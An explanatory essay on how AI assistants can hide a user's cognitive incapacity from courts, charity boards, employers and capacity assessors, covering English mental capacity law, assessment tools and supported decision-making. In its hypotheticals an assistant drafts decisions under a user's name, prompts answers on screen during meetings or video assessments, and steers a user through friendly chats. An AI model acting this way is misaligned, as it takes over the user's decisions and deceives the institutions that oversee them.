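# When AI Assistance Hides a Person's Incapacity from Courts, Employers and Oversight Bodies

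## What institutions check, and how help can hide incapacity

Some decisions are valid only if the person has the capacity to make them. A court needs to know that a litigant can follow the case, a hospital needs to know that a patient understands the operation, and a charity needs to know that its trustees can weigh what they vote on. These institutions seldom test for capacity. They rely on ordinary signs of trouble, such as a muddled letter, a missed deadline or the same question asked three times in one meeting, and look more closely when they notice several. An AI assistant that writes the letters and keeps track of the dates can remove those signs while the person's understanding continues to fail. Masking is help that removes the visible signs of incapacity without giving the person the ability the institution is checking for.

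A hypothetical trustee with advancing dementia has sat for fifteen years on the board of a small charity that owns a building. Before each meeting, her AI assistant summarizes the papers in half a page. It also drafts her emails to the other trustees, and during the board's video meetings it suggests on her screen what to say. Her emails are better than they used to be, her remarks are to the point, and she votes to sell the building. She would be unable to tell a colleague the next day what the charity had sold, but her colleagues have no reason to ask.

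She is the principal, the person the assistant acts for and in whose name the result goes out. The board is the overseeing institution, which must judge whether she is fit for the role.

### Capacity, competence and impairment

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to decide that matter when the decision has to be made. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* add that the loss can be partial, can come and go, and can affect some matters but not others. The trustee may be able to decide in the morning whether to have her hip replaced but unable in the afternoon to weigh the sale of a building, so neither her diagnosis nor her emails settle whether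 she has capacity for a particular decision.

Legal capacity, by contrast, is the ability to hold rights and duties and to exercise them, as the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defines it in *General comment No. 1* (2014). The Committee holds that a deficit in mental capacity, real or perceived, never justifies taking legal capacity away. English law does not go that far. A contract made by someone who lacks the capacity to contract is generally voidable (it can be undone), but according to the *Explanatory Notes*, this applies only if the other side knew of the incapacity or "must be taken to have known". If a firm has seen only an assistant's lucid emails, and not the confused letters the customer might have written alone, it can plausibly say it had no way of knowing. The customer may then lose this protection and be held to the contract.

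Competence is the skill to do a job to the required standard. A new treasurer who is bad with numbers should not be doing the accounts, even if they have full mental capacity.

"Impairment" has two meanings. In the Mental Capacity Act it is the problem with the mind or brain that causes a person's inability to make a decision, while in medical licensing it is the effect of a health condition on a doctor's work. The Federation of State Physician Health Programs' *Physician Illness, Disability, and Impairment*, an American policy statement from 2022, defines a physician's impairment as the inability to practise "with reasonable skill and safety due to a health condition". On that definition a doctor can be ill or disabled without being impaired, and the degree of impairment depends partly on the type of practice and on how the doctor has adapted. A surgeon with a bad tremor may be impaired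 in the operating theatre while keeping all their mental capacity, legal capacity and knowledge. The same surgeon may no longer be impaired after moving to a teaching post, even if the tremor is no better.

The trustee shows the reverse pattern. She lacks the mental capacity to decide on this sale, but she legally remains a trustee until she resigns or someone removes her. If she is a retired surveyor, she may also still be better at spotting damp than anyone else involved.

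### Compensation, support and replacement

Help from an assistant comes in three kinds, and much of the argument about masking turns on keeping them apart.

In compensation, the person and the tool together reliably do what the institution needs. The Alzheimer's Association, an American charity, suggests technology-based reminders and "buddy" employees for workers with dementia who want to keep working and still can. If a caretaker's phone reminds him every evening to lock the gate, and he always does, his employer is getting the work it pays for.

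In supported decision-making, the person makes the decision and has help understanding, weighing or communicating it. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, interviewed 31 older people with cognitive impairment, and a relative or doctor for each of 14 others, about health apps and chatbots that use generative AI. In two of the examples, the AI left the recalling to the person. One woman described an app that advised her on food only after she had tried to recall whether and when she had eaten that day. A man who had mislaid his medicine was asked about a drawer he might have opened the day before, and worked back from there.

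In replacement, the assistant decides and the decision goes out under the person's name. The UN committee says that support "should never amount to substitute decision-making". In the study by Meng and colleagues, one man's daughter openly took over a decision from him. His system had advised him not to decide alone and to show her the screen, and "after she read it, she told me what to do". An assistant that writes the decision itself and leaves its user only to press "send" takes over just as much, but nobody else is present.

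These are hard to tell apart from outside, and one can turn into another without any change in the software. In her first year with the assistant, the trustee reads the summary, disagrees with some of it and asks about the rest, which is support. Two years later she reads the suggestions aloud. Meng and colleagues report something close to this drift. In many of their cases, an apparent gain in safety or ease of use came from the user taking less part. As the impairment got worse, the tension between safety and autonomy became harder to see because people were less able to notice or object. Interviews about health apps cannot show how common this is in letters to courts or boards, but they do give a reason not to read smoother results as a sign that the person is coping better.

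### Checking the output or checking the person

If an institution cares only about the output, help that replaces a person's own ability hides nothing it needs to know. A regulator that only needs accurate accounts by a certain date, for example, will be satisfied whoever or whatever prepared them. But for consent to surgery, a will or a licensing exam, the institution needs to know what the person understands, and a good piece of text is only evidence of that. The same is true of litigation capacity, the mental capacity to conduct a particular court case. In the High Court's *TLA v Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2026), Judge Carmel Wall had to decide whether the claimant, who was representing himself in a case he had begun in December 2021, had this capacity. Good paperwork alone could not have answered that question.

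A trustee's vote also belongs with the checks on the person, although trustees may rely heavily on others. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, accepts that most trustees are not legal or technical experts. Its *Decision making for charity trustees* requires them to be sufficiently informed and allows them to take professional advice, but they remain responsible for the decision. *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also from the Commission, applies this to AI. Trustees must not delegate decisions to AI or base them on AI-generated content alone, and they may be in breach of their duties if the charity relies solely on AI advice for a critical decision without reasonable independent checks. A trustee may therefore use the half-page summary if they can think about what is in it, but may not just read out the suggestions, even if the sale was a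 good one.

AI assistance hides inattention as well as incapacity. Plenty of trustees with nothing wrong with them skim the papers and vote with the chair, and an assistant will make them look diligent too. They could do the reading if the board insisted, but a trustee with dementia could not. If the board believes she is diligent, it will not think to offer her simpler papers, more time or a dignified way to step down.

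Many roles involve both checks. A clinic wants correct prescriptions, which are output, and also a doctor who can cope with unusual patients. An assistant that catches forgotten doses may compensate fully during routine prescribing but not at all in an emergency. The definition of compensation requires the person and the tool to perform reliably together, including when the tool is down or the question is new. The same help can also be harmless in one setting and misleading in another. Software that tidies a dyslexic electrician's application letter hides nothing the employer needs to know, but if the applicant is a proofreader, it might hide the lack of a skill the job requires.

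### What a clear letter is worth

How much does an institution lose when the signs go? A small calculation gives the shape of the answer. All its figures are illustrative.

Suppose 2,000 people write to a court, and 200 of them (10%) lack the capacity the court is concerned with. Without help, 90% of the capable writers send a clear letter, and so do 10% of the incapable ones. The court then receives 1,620 clear letters from capable people and 20 from incapable people. A clear letter therefore lowers the chance that its writer lacks capacity from 10% to about 1.2% (20 in 1,640).

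Now let people use assistants, and suppose that with an assistant 95% of both groups send clear letters.

| Who uses an assistant | Clear letters from capable writers | Clear letters from incapable writers | Chance that the writer of a clear letter lacks capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,620 | 20 | 1.2% |
| Half of each group | 1,665 | 105 | 5.9% |
| Everyone | 1,710 | 190 | 10% |

If everyone has an assistant, a clear letter leaves the chance at 10%, where it started, because both groups then produce clear letters at the same rate. This is true however good the letters are. A clear letter is informative without help because one group produces them at nine times the rate of the other.

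Without assistants, the court gets 360 muddled letters, half of them from people who lack capacity, so following up every one would reach 180 of the 200 incapable writers. When half of each group, capable and incapable, uses an assistant, the court gets 230 muddled letters, 95 of them (41%) from incapable writers. To the clerk who follows them up, a muddled letter still seems almost as reliable a warning sign as before. But following up every muddled letter now reaches fewer than half of the incapable writers, and nothing in the clerk's files would show that.

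Suppose the court could also tell which letters were written with an assistant. In the half-and-half case, a clear unaided letter would again mean a 1.2% chance of incapacity. A clear assisted letter would mean a 10% chance, the same as before the court read it, so only the unaided letters would be useful as evidence. Nine in ten people who used an assistant would be capable, so a court that treated assistance itself as suspicious would mostly burden capable people, many of them disabled.

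Real use is well below half, at least among older people in Britain. Rogers, McGeown and Moshfeghi (2026), in *Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia*, found that 13 of 92 respondents with mild cognitive impairment or dementia used generative AI (14.1%), as did 27 of the 194 others (13.9%). Use was nearly equal in the two groups, as assumed in the middle row of the table. If 14% of each group used an assistant, the chance that the writer of a clear letter lacks capacity would be about 2.6%, roughly double the unaided figure. This calculation shows how sensitive a clear letter, as a sign of capacity, is to AI use. It is not an estimate of the actual risk, because a diagnosis is not incapacity and the people in the survey mostly used these tools to find information, typically less than once a month.

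### Spouses, secretaries and software

People hid cognitive decline, their own and each other's, long before software could help them do it. *How people come to recognise a problem and seek medical help* (Perry-Young, Owen and colleagues, 2016) brings together nine interview studies of the period before a dementia diagnosis. Some people with dementia denied the problem or covered it up, and one wife could not convince anyone that something was wrong because her husband "could really fool people".

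Families' help can also hide a person's incapacity. Parker, Barlow and colleagues (2021), in *The Bubble of Normalisation*, spoke to 12 London carers of people whose dementia came to light only through a hospital stay for something else. The carers had explained the changes away and done what the person no longer could. When staff at her mother's supported accommodation asked for a dementia assessment, one carer resisted because she feared her mother would lose her home. General practitioners in *Barriers in providing primary care for immigrant patients with dementia* described relatives who took over household tasks and kept up a facade of normal life, which made early signs of dementia harder to spot.

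An AI assistant costs less than a private secretary. The kind of cover a secretary can give used to be available mainly to people with staff or devoted relatives, but software now gives much of it to anyone with a phone. In Canadian Lawyer's *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, Paquette, a judge of the Superior Court of Quebec, says that AI has sharply cut the cost and effort of producing documents, and that filings from many people without lawyers have grown longer. She says many of these filings look polished but lack substance. An AI assistant is also available at any hour, unlike a spouse or secretary.

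The larger difference is privacy: when a human helper covers for someone, at least the helper usually knows about the difficulties, but when an AI assistant does it, there may be nobody who knows. The wife whose husband fooled everyone else was not fooled herself, and all but one of the 12 carers whom Parker and colleagues interviewed knew that the person was having difficulties.

Human witnesses are an imperfect safeguard, because they wait and some actively obstruct. In the studies that Perry-Young and colleagues cite, the average time from first signs to first medical consultation ranged from 8 to 52 months. This is probably too low, since everyone in those studies did eventually see a doctor. Still, a carer or close relative most often starts the search for a diagnosis, as Parker and colleagues note, and a doctor or judge can question a relative. Seven of the 12 people with dementia in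 their study had been living alone. When someone in that position rings a daughter for help with a form, the daughter also learns that forms have become difficult. If an assistant deals with the form instead, the person may stop ringing and the daughter may not find out.

Designers decide how private these systems are, though. Some of the systems in the study by Meng and colleagues sent abnormal health data directly to carers. One would not let a man with mild impairment change the time of a reminder until a second person had confirmed the change by face recognition. A system like that lets someone else see how the user is managing by taking a trivial decision away from a person who could very likely have made it.

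### How much is documented

Hardly any documented case shows an AI assistant hiding a legal incapacity from a court, an employer or a board. The evidence is mostly conjecture and near misses. In a Wall Street Journal column that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, Callum Borchers suggested that AI could shield a declining chief executive much as image managers shield a politician. He had ChatGPT draft a boss's answer to an employee's question about layoffs, and described tools that remove stumbles from a recording by cloning the speaker's voice, or that redirect the speaker's gaze towards the camera. He named no executive who had used them to hide a decline. The polished but empty filings that Paquette described are real, but they show only that polished writing is no longer a reliable sign of substance. They came from people without lawyers, and nothing in her account suggests that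 those people lacked capacity.

The small number of recorded cases is weak evidence either way about how common masking is. Successful masking leads to no judgment or disciplinary finding, so the cases that surface will be those where it failed, perhaps because a judge asked a question in person and got no sensible answer. But people in serious decline may struggle to use an assistant at all. Among the few generative AI users in the survey by Rogers and colleagues, those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia rated their ability to use it on their own at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the others. One respondent in the impaired group had nonetheless just started using AI, believing "it could be of great help as my condition progresses".

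## How mental capacity is assessed when a person uses an assistant

An institution that receives a clear letter but doubts the writer's capacity can ask for a capacity assessment, in which a doctor, social worker or solicitor talks to the person about the decision. In England and Wales the assessor applies the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which came into force in 2007, long before people could use AI assistants in an assessment. Its rules about help fit an AI assistant fairly well, but the assessor must still work out how much of an answer is the person's own.

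### Where the assessor starts

The Act presumes that a person has capacity. Anyone who claims otherwise has to prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. Section 2 rules out a finding based merely on age, appearance, or a condition or behaviour that might lead others to unjustified assumptions. Using an AI assistant is therefore no evidence of incapacity, and an assessor needs some other reason for doubt.

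Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), the leading case on the Mental Capacity Act's test, the UK Supreme Court treated this as a condition that anyone challenging a person's capacity must meet. The steps can be substantial. In that case, the council hired a psychologist to work with JB, the man whose capacity was in question, on what he did not understand. Letting someone use an assistant they already own and know how to use is among the most practicable forms of help. An assessment is therefore incomplete if the assessor takes the assistant away, hears muddled answers and stops there.

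The Act also protects unwise decisions. A person with capacity may sell a house too cheaply, and the low price alone does not prove incapacity. The Supreme Court contrasted three ways of judging capacity: by outcome (whether the decision is sensible), by status (the person's age or diagnosis) and by function (whether the person can go through the process of deciding). Parliament chose the functional test. With an assistant that steers users towards sensible choices, nearly everyone would pass an outcome test. A functional test is harder to pass that way because the assessor asks how the person reached the choice.

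### The order of questions after JB

JB was an autistic man who wanted sexual relationships with women. He understood the mechanics of sex, pregnancy and disease, but not that a partner could withdraw her consent partway through. The trial judge framed the decision as whether to *consent to* sexual relations, and did not require JB to understand the other person's consent. The Court of Appeal and then the Supreme Court framed it as whether to *engage in* sexual relations, which did require him to understand the other person's consent.

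An assessor therefore has to name the decision first, because the relevant information depends on it. That information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding, and the Supreme Court held that these include consequences for other people. For the charity trustee in the earlier example, the relevant information would probably include what happens to the people who use the building.

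The list must also stay short. The court warned against expecting someone whose capacity is in doubt to foresee more consequences, or to reason more finely, than people with full capacity do. This warning matters more now that an assistant can produce forty considerations about a house sale in a few seconds, because most people who sell houses would fail an assessment that covered all forty.

With the decision named and the information listed, the assessor turns to the functional test in section 3. A person is unable to decide if they cannot do any one of these four things:

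- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

The assessor considers the cause only if the person fails, and asks whether it is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The Supreme Court required a "clear causative nexus" between the impairment or disturbance and the failure. The Court of Appeal later allowed an appeal by a man known as ZX because the lower court had looked only for a connection, according to Mondaq's *Lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations*.

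The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Code of Practice* reverses this order and puts the impairment first. The government has not updated it since 2007, and a 2022 draft was not adopted. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* explains that professionals must have regard to the Code but should depart from it where case law has overtaken it. The order matters when a person uses an assistant, because an assessor who begins with a dementia diagnosis may read every glance at a tablet as a symptom, while one who begins with the decision has to find out why the person looked at it.

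Asking about the cause also keeps some people outside the Act. For example, a healthy man who has let a chatbot pick his investments for years may be unable to explain any of them. He may be unwise, but without an impairment he does not lack capacity under the Act.

### The American model and its interview

American clinicians mostly use a model that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in the 1980s. It also covers four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Appreciation means applying the facts to oneself. A patient may repeat accurately that untreated gangrene kills and still insist that her own black foot is only dirty. English law would deal with her mostly under "use or weigh", which covers much of both appreciation and reasoning. The American model does not list retention separately, but a patient who cannot remember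 an explanation for a minute or two will do badly on understanding.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T, turns this model into an interview of about 15 to 20 minutes. The clinician explains the patient's condition and the proposed treatment, asks the patient to repeat this in their own words, and then asks whether they believe it applies to them. The clinician also asks how the options compare and how each would affect daily life. Understanding is scored from 0 to 6, appreciation from 0 to 4, reasoning from 0 to 8 and the expression of a choice from 0 to 2. The test has no pass mark, so the clinician still has to judge whether the patient has capacity.

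Trained raters agree closely on MacCAT-T scores. Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi (1997), in *The MacCAT-T*, reported agreement of 0.99 for understanding, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation, where 1 is perfect. Interviewers also agree well on whether a patient has capacity. In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (Cairns, Maddock and colleagues, 2005), two interviewers assessed 55 patients using the MacCAT-T and a clinical interview. Their yes-or-no judgments of capacity agreed at a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

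These figures measure whether two assessors interpret the same patient in the same way, not whether the patient is being prompted. If a patient were reading answers off a hidden screen, two good raters would probably agree very closely, but both would be wrong about the patient's capacity.

### Why a memory screen is not a capacity test

Families and institutions sometimes use a quicker test, such as the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA). It takes about ten minutes and is scored out of 30, and its developers treated 26 or more as normal. The person draws a clock, names some animals, counts down from 100 by sevens and tries to recall five words a few minutes after hearing them. The MoCA screens for cognitive impairment, and no item on it concerns the decision the person faces.

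A cognitive screening score does not establish whether a person has the capacity to decide to sell her house. A person who forgets all five words in the recall task may still know that she wants to live near her son and that this means giving up the house. Another may score 29 out of 30 while believing that the buyer is an agent of the secret police.

Low scores on cognitive screens are some evidence of incapacity. In *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?*, Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011) pooled studies of an older 30-point screen, the Mini-Mental State Examination. A score below 20 multiplied the odds of incapacity by about six, and a score above 24 cut them to about a seventh. Scores from 20 to 24 left the odds almost unchanged. This limits the screen's usefulness, because many people whose capacity is in real doubt score in that range. A screening result can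 be a reason to assess someone's capacity, or a clue to the cause if they are found unable to decide.

People also take these screens without aids, so a score shows nothing about how they would manage a decision with help.

### What the assistant can supply

| Ability | What an assistant can supply | What has to come from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Plain-language explanation, pictures, reading aloud, patient repetition | The gist in their own words, including what would follow from each choice |
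| Retain | Notes, reminders, a record of earlier conversations | Holding the main facts in mind long enough to choose |
| Use or weigh | A list of pros and cons, questions to think about | Which points matter to them, and a choice that takes account of those points |
| Communicate | Wording, spelling, a synthetic voice | The choice itself |

An assistant can help most with understanding. Under section 3, a person counts as understanding if they can follow an explanation suited to their circumstances, "using simple language, visual aids or any other means". A chatbot explaining a lease for the sixth time clearly qualifies as such a means. But if its summary omits the service charge, the person may understand the summary without understanding the decision, so the assessor should check the chatbot's explanation against the list of relevant information.

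Under the Act, retaining information for a short time can be enough. The *Code of Practice* lists notebooks and voice recorders as things that can help, and an assistant's notes are not very different. But the person must still hold some of the information in mind at the same time. If a man reads about the price of a flat and then about the flat itself, but has forgotten the price by the time he finishes, he cannot compare them, even if his tablet stores both.

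Weighing information is the hardest part of a decision to help with. A list of pros and cons supports the person's own weighing, but adding "on balance, you should sell" at the bottom supplies a decision, and a tired or impaired reader may go straight to that line. Following advice is not in itself a sign of incapacity, since capable people routinely do what their solicitor suggests, often with only a rough idea why. The assessor needs to find out whether the person could have rejected the advice for a reason of their own.

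Help with communication raises few legal problems, because section 3 allows a person to communicate a decision by any means and, according to the *Explanatory Notes*, the other three abilities cover the vast majority of cases. But it makes assessment harder, because an assistant that supplies the wording also removes the hesitations and lost trains of thought that point to problems with those three abilities.

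### Assessments by video and on paper

An assessor in the same room as the person can see a tablet on the table and ask about it, but on a video call the assessor sees only the person's face and the background. An assistant can listen to the questions and show suggested answers next to the assessor's picture on the person's screen, where reading them looks much like eye contact. Relatives were whispering answers from behind the camera before assistants could do this, but they sometimes make a noise that the assessor can hear.

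Video interviews are still useful because some people are calmer and clearer at home than in a clinic, and may accept only a remote interview. An assessor can ask the person to share their screen and show how they normally use the assistant, which is friendlier and more informative than demanding that they turn it off. Questions that depend on the previous answer also help, although a fast assistant can answer those too. If the decision is serious and the answers seem oddly smooth, it is sensible to visit the person.

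Documents alone are weak evidence of capacity, because an assessor who works only from emails, forms and medical notes may be measuring the assistant's abilities instead of the person's. Courts already had other reasons to be cautious about such evidence. The New Law Journal reported that in *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (2025), a case about capacity to conduct legal proceedings, the Court of Protection put limited weight on expert evidence based solely on papers. If a person refuses to be interviewed, papers may be all that is available. The assessor can still look for writing from before the person began using an assistant, and for witnesses who have talked to them recently.

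Even a good in-person interview can miss incapacity, because people with some brain injuries can talk sensibly about a task they cannot carry out. In its guideline on mental capacity, NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advises assessors to supplement interviews with real-life observation for people whose planning and self-control are impaired. For someone who uses an assistant, this could mean sitting beside them while they deal with the morning's post.

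### Selling a house

Ruth, a hypothetical widow of 81 with Alzheimer's disease, has an offer of £400,000 for her house. She plans to buy a flat near her son for £310,000, with a service charge of £3,000 a year. Her emails to her solicitor are excellent, but on the phone she has asked him twice in one week who is buying the house, so he arranges an assessment.

The assessor defines the decision Ruth faces as whether to sell her house and move to a particular flat. Whether she can manage money in general is a separate, broader question. She needs to understand that she would have to leave the house, that the sale would be hard to undo, and that she could instead stay there with help. She also needs to know roughly what the house is worth, where she would live and what that would cost. She does not need to know how conveyancing works.

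When Ruth is assessed with the assistant, she keeps her tablet and the assessor sits where she can see the screen. Good answers show that Ruth and the software can answer well together, but the assessor learns more from what Ruth types. If she asks "how much was the service charge?", she is using the assistant like a notebook, to look up a fact. If she asks "should I sell?" and reads out the reply, the assessor has learned what the software recommends. Poor answers even with the tablet would be fairly strong evidence that Ruth cannot make this decision, provided that she is not ill or exhausted and that the assessor has tried other help.

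After a rest, Ruth agrees to put aside the tablet that runs her assistant. The assessor explains the sale herself and leaves a page of large print on the table. If Ruth can say what she would gain and lose, and why she prefers the flat, she has capacity and the tablet is a convenience. If she can't, she needs more help than a printed page, but the assessor can't yet conclude that she lacks capacity.

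A week later, Ruth has her tablet back, with her notes and plain explanations available but the recommendations switched off. The assessor goes over the basics again and asks her to suppose three things. Her son has taken a job in Canada. The service charge has risen to £9,000 a year, so the £90,000 left over from the sale would cover it for ten years instead of thirty. The buyer would like to keep the curtains.

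Suppose Ruth answers that there is no point in moving if her son will not be there. She has connected a new fact to something she cares about, which an answer prepared the week before could not have done. Saying that she will go anyway because of the stairs would show the same ability. But if she says, a minute after hearing about Canada, that she is looking forward to living near her son, she is probably repeating an old reason without weighing anything. If only the curtains change her mind, the assessor should find out why before drawing a conclusion, because they may matter to her for a reason such as having sewn them herself. Forgetting the previous week's interview would matter little, because the Act does not require her to remember for that long.

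| With the assistant | Without it | Later, facts changed, no recommendations | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Adapts | Ruth has capacity, and the assistant is a convenience |
| Clear | Lost | Adapts | Ruth has capacity with support, and needs that support when she signs |
| Clear | Lost | Repeats old reasons | The assistant was probably doing the weighing |
| Muddled | Clear | Adapts | The assistant is getting in her way |
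| Clear | Clear | Lost | Capacity may fluctuate, or it was a bad day, so repeat the interview |
| Lost | Lost | Lost | Ruth probably lacks capacity for this decision, if other help fails too |

The second row matters in practice because the Act concerns capacity at the time the decision has to be made. If Ruth can decide only with a patient explanation in front of her, someone has to make sure she has one on the day she signs, even if an assessment three weeks earlier found that she had capacity.

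In the third row and the last row, the assessor still has to ask what is causing Ruth's difficulty. She may be repeating herself because her son has told her what to say, or she may be confused because nobody explained that the flat is leasehold. Neither would be an inability caused by Alzheimer's disease, though pressure from her son would raise the separate question of undue influence.

The sequence applies the statute, but it has no reliability figures like those for the MacCAT-T. Ruth may do better in a later interview because she has had practice, or worse because it takes place at four in the afternoon, when many people with dementia are most confused. Holding all the interviews at the same time of day reduces some of this variation. Three interviews are also a lot to ask of anyone, so they are reasonable for a decision about a house but excessive for one about a gym membership.

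### Is it like taking away her spectacles?

If Ruth has used an assistant every day for two years, interviewing her without it seems as unfair as taking away her glasses to test whether she understands a written contract. The interview would measure how well she copes with suddenly losing the assistant, a situation she would never otherwise face. This kind of interview also penalizes disabled people most, because they rely on such tools most.

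This argument is right about the final verdict, and the duty to give all practicable help first already reflects it. It also matters little that an assistant might break down one day, because Ruth, unlike a pharmacist who has to be reliable every working hour, needs capacity for one decision, which can wait until the tablet is charged.

Using an assistant is only partly like wearing spectacles, which bring the page into focus without affecting what the reader concludes from it. Reading a document aloud or simplifying it is similar, but recommending a decision is more like a friend answering for the person. An assistant can enlarge the print, explain a clause and recommend signing in one reply, and the user may not notice where the explanation ends and the recommendation begins.

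A fair assessor would therefore let the person keep the device and withhold only particular functions, as in Ruth's last interview, whenever the software allows it. If it does not, a short interview without the assistant is still useful for finding out what kind of help the person needs, as long as they know why the assessor is asking and can say no. A refusal should not count against them, because many people with nothing to hide would refuse to hand over their phone.

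### Guidance on AI in assessments

The guidance that professional bodies and public authorities published in 2025 and 2026 is mostly about the assessor's own use of AI. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (March 2026) takes the strictest view. It calls any reliance on AI to complete assessments of capacity or best interests, beyond transcribing interviews, "profoundly problematic", even if a human checks the result. It adds that, until the courts have ruled on the matter, using AI for evidence filed in court carries significant legal risks, especially if the assessor does not disclose it. Islington Council's milder *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* tells the council's social workers that AI should support their judgment, not replace it, and notes that there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care.

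AI transcription tools can also introduce errors into the record of an assessment. 39 Essex Chambers cite an Ada Lovelace Institute report in which a social worker described an AI summary that recorded suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. Omissions could matter more for assessing capacity. If, hypothetically, Ruth took four attempts to say who is buying her house and the assessor's summarizing tool wrote "Ruth identified the buyer", the summary would hide the difficulty that the interview was meant to reveal. This risk is a good reason to keep the recording.

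There seems to be no comparable guidance on AI use by the person being assessed. The *Code of Practice* predates these assistants. In June 2026 the Association of Lifetime Lawyers, whose members advise older and vulnerable clients, published guidance on assessing financial capacity, which the July issue of 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) recommends as a structured and defensible approach. It would be sensible for the assessor's structured record to include which assistant the person used, what it was set to do, what it displayed during the interview, and which answers the person gave before looking at it. This would help a judge reading the report a year later distinguish Ruth's reasons from reasons the software supplied.

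## Supported and substituted decision-making

If an assessor finds that Ruth cannot decide whether to sell her house, even with help, English law lets someone else decide for her. This is substituted decision-making, and the UN body that oversees the main disability treaty wants states to abolish it. It holds that Ruth should get more support and the decision should remain hers, however she does in the assessment. If that is right, it is unclear what incapacity an AI assistant could hide.

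### Article 12 and the universal view

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires states to give them access to the support they need to exercise that capacity, with safeguards against abuse.

In its 2014 general comment, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reads this article to mean that all people have legal capacity simply because they are human. States once denied it to women, particularly when they married, and the Committee considers denying it to disabled people a similar wrong. The Committee rejects the functional test because states apply it in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and because the test assumes that the inner workings of a mind can be measured and takes a basic right from anyone who fails.

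Comparing Ruth with the healthy man who invested on a chatbot's advice shows why the charge of discrimination is serious. Ruth may explain her house sale no worse than he explains his investments, yet only she could lose the right to decide, because her difficulty comes from Alzheimer's disease. Requiring an impairment protects most people from having a court run their affairs, but that protection does not justify testing only disabled people.

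The Committee would also replace the "best interests" standard. If, after serious efforts, nobody can establish what a person wants, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not on what they think would be good for the person.

The Committee defines substituted decision-making by three features: the system removes legal capacity, even for a single decision; someone other than the person can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will; and the decision follows the person's supposed objective best interests. The 2014 text joined these features with "and", but the *General comment No. 1 (2014) Corrigendum* (2018) changed this to "or". The definition now includes court-appointed decision-makers who faithfully do what the person wants, whereas the old wording arguably left them out.

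The Committee wants guardianship abolished, so offering support alongside it is not enough. It has not softened this position, and in 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish "all forms of substituted decision-making" (compiled in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

### Substitution as a last resort

Several states disagree. When they ratified the Convention, Australia and Canada declared that they understood Article 12 to permit substitution in some circumstances. In August 2026 Ireland told the Committee that it would keep its reservation and allow substitution where "necessary", as The Irish Times reported in *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told*.

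The text of Article 12 gives these states an argument. It requires measures relating to legal capacity to be proportionate, last for the shortest possible time and undergo regular independent review. These limits make more sense for a power to override someone than for help that the person can refuse at any time. The Committee, however, treats them as safeguards on support. A group of mental health specialists led by Melvyn Freeman also argued on practical grounds, in The Lancet Psychiatry in 2015, that an absolute ban on substitution could endanger other rights, including the rights to health and life.

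Abolishing substituted decision-making is difficult when a patient is unconscious, because someone else has to choose the treatment. A critic will say that "best interpretation" is still substitution, but the standard is different, since the choice depends on what the patient would want. The Committee has more trouble with a woman whose clear and settled wish depends on a delusion and is likely to kill her. It defends the right to take risks and make mistakes, but people who take a risk usually know about it, and she may not.

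Those who accept substituted decision-making as a last resort have to explain how they will stop courts from using it sooner. Ireland passed a law in 2015 designed to put a person's own wishes first. According to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*, the country's Supreme Court found the High Court had misapplied that law's principles when it appointed someone to make decisions for a young woman.

A manipulative supporter is a problem for both sides of the debate over supported and substituted decision-making. Suppose a man's nephew helps him manage his money and persuades him to lend the nephew most of it. The uncle is afraid the nephew will stop visiting, so he insists on keeping him as his supporter. Removing the nephew overrides the uncle's choice, but respecting that choice may only give the nephew what he wants.

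The Committee recognizes undue influence by signs of "fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation", and wants third parties to be able to challenge a supporter. A court could cancel the loan without declaring the uncle incapable, as it can for anyone under undue influence. Cancelling it helps less if he makes the same loan again next month. A court that accepts substituted decision-making as a last resort could put someone else in charge of his money, but he would then lose control of it because of what his nephew did.

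An AI assistant could steer the uncle just as firmly without aggression or threats. Someone would have to find the manipulation in a long record of friendly conversations.

### Support agreements in Delaware and Ireland

Delaware's *Supported Decision-Making Act* lets an adult sign a written agreement with a supporter in front of two witnesses. The agreement lists the kinds of decision the supporter may help with. Ireland's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, most of which came into force in April 2023, has more levels of help. A decision-making assistant helps the person decide, and a co-decision-maker decides jointly with them. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a representative to decide for the person. The Act keeps a functional test of capacity much like the English one.

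| | Delaware supporter | Irish decision-making assistant | Irish co-decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may serve | Any "person", including a company | Another adult | An adult relative or friend whom the person already trusts |
| Who may not | The principal's employer, employees and most paid service providers, unless they are close family; anyone under a protection order | Anyone convicted of an offence against the person; owners and staff of the person's care home, unless they are close family; bankrupts, if the role covers property | The same people |
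| Main tasks | Explain options, find information, communicate decisions | Explain options, find out what the person wants, help them decide and express the decision | The same, plus making the decision jointly |
| Legal effect | The decision counts as the principal's | The decision counts as the person's | Once the agreement is on the official register, nobody can challenge a decision under it for lack of capacity |

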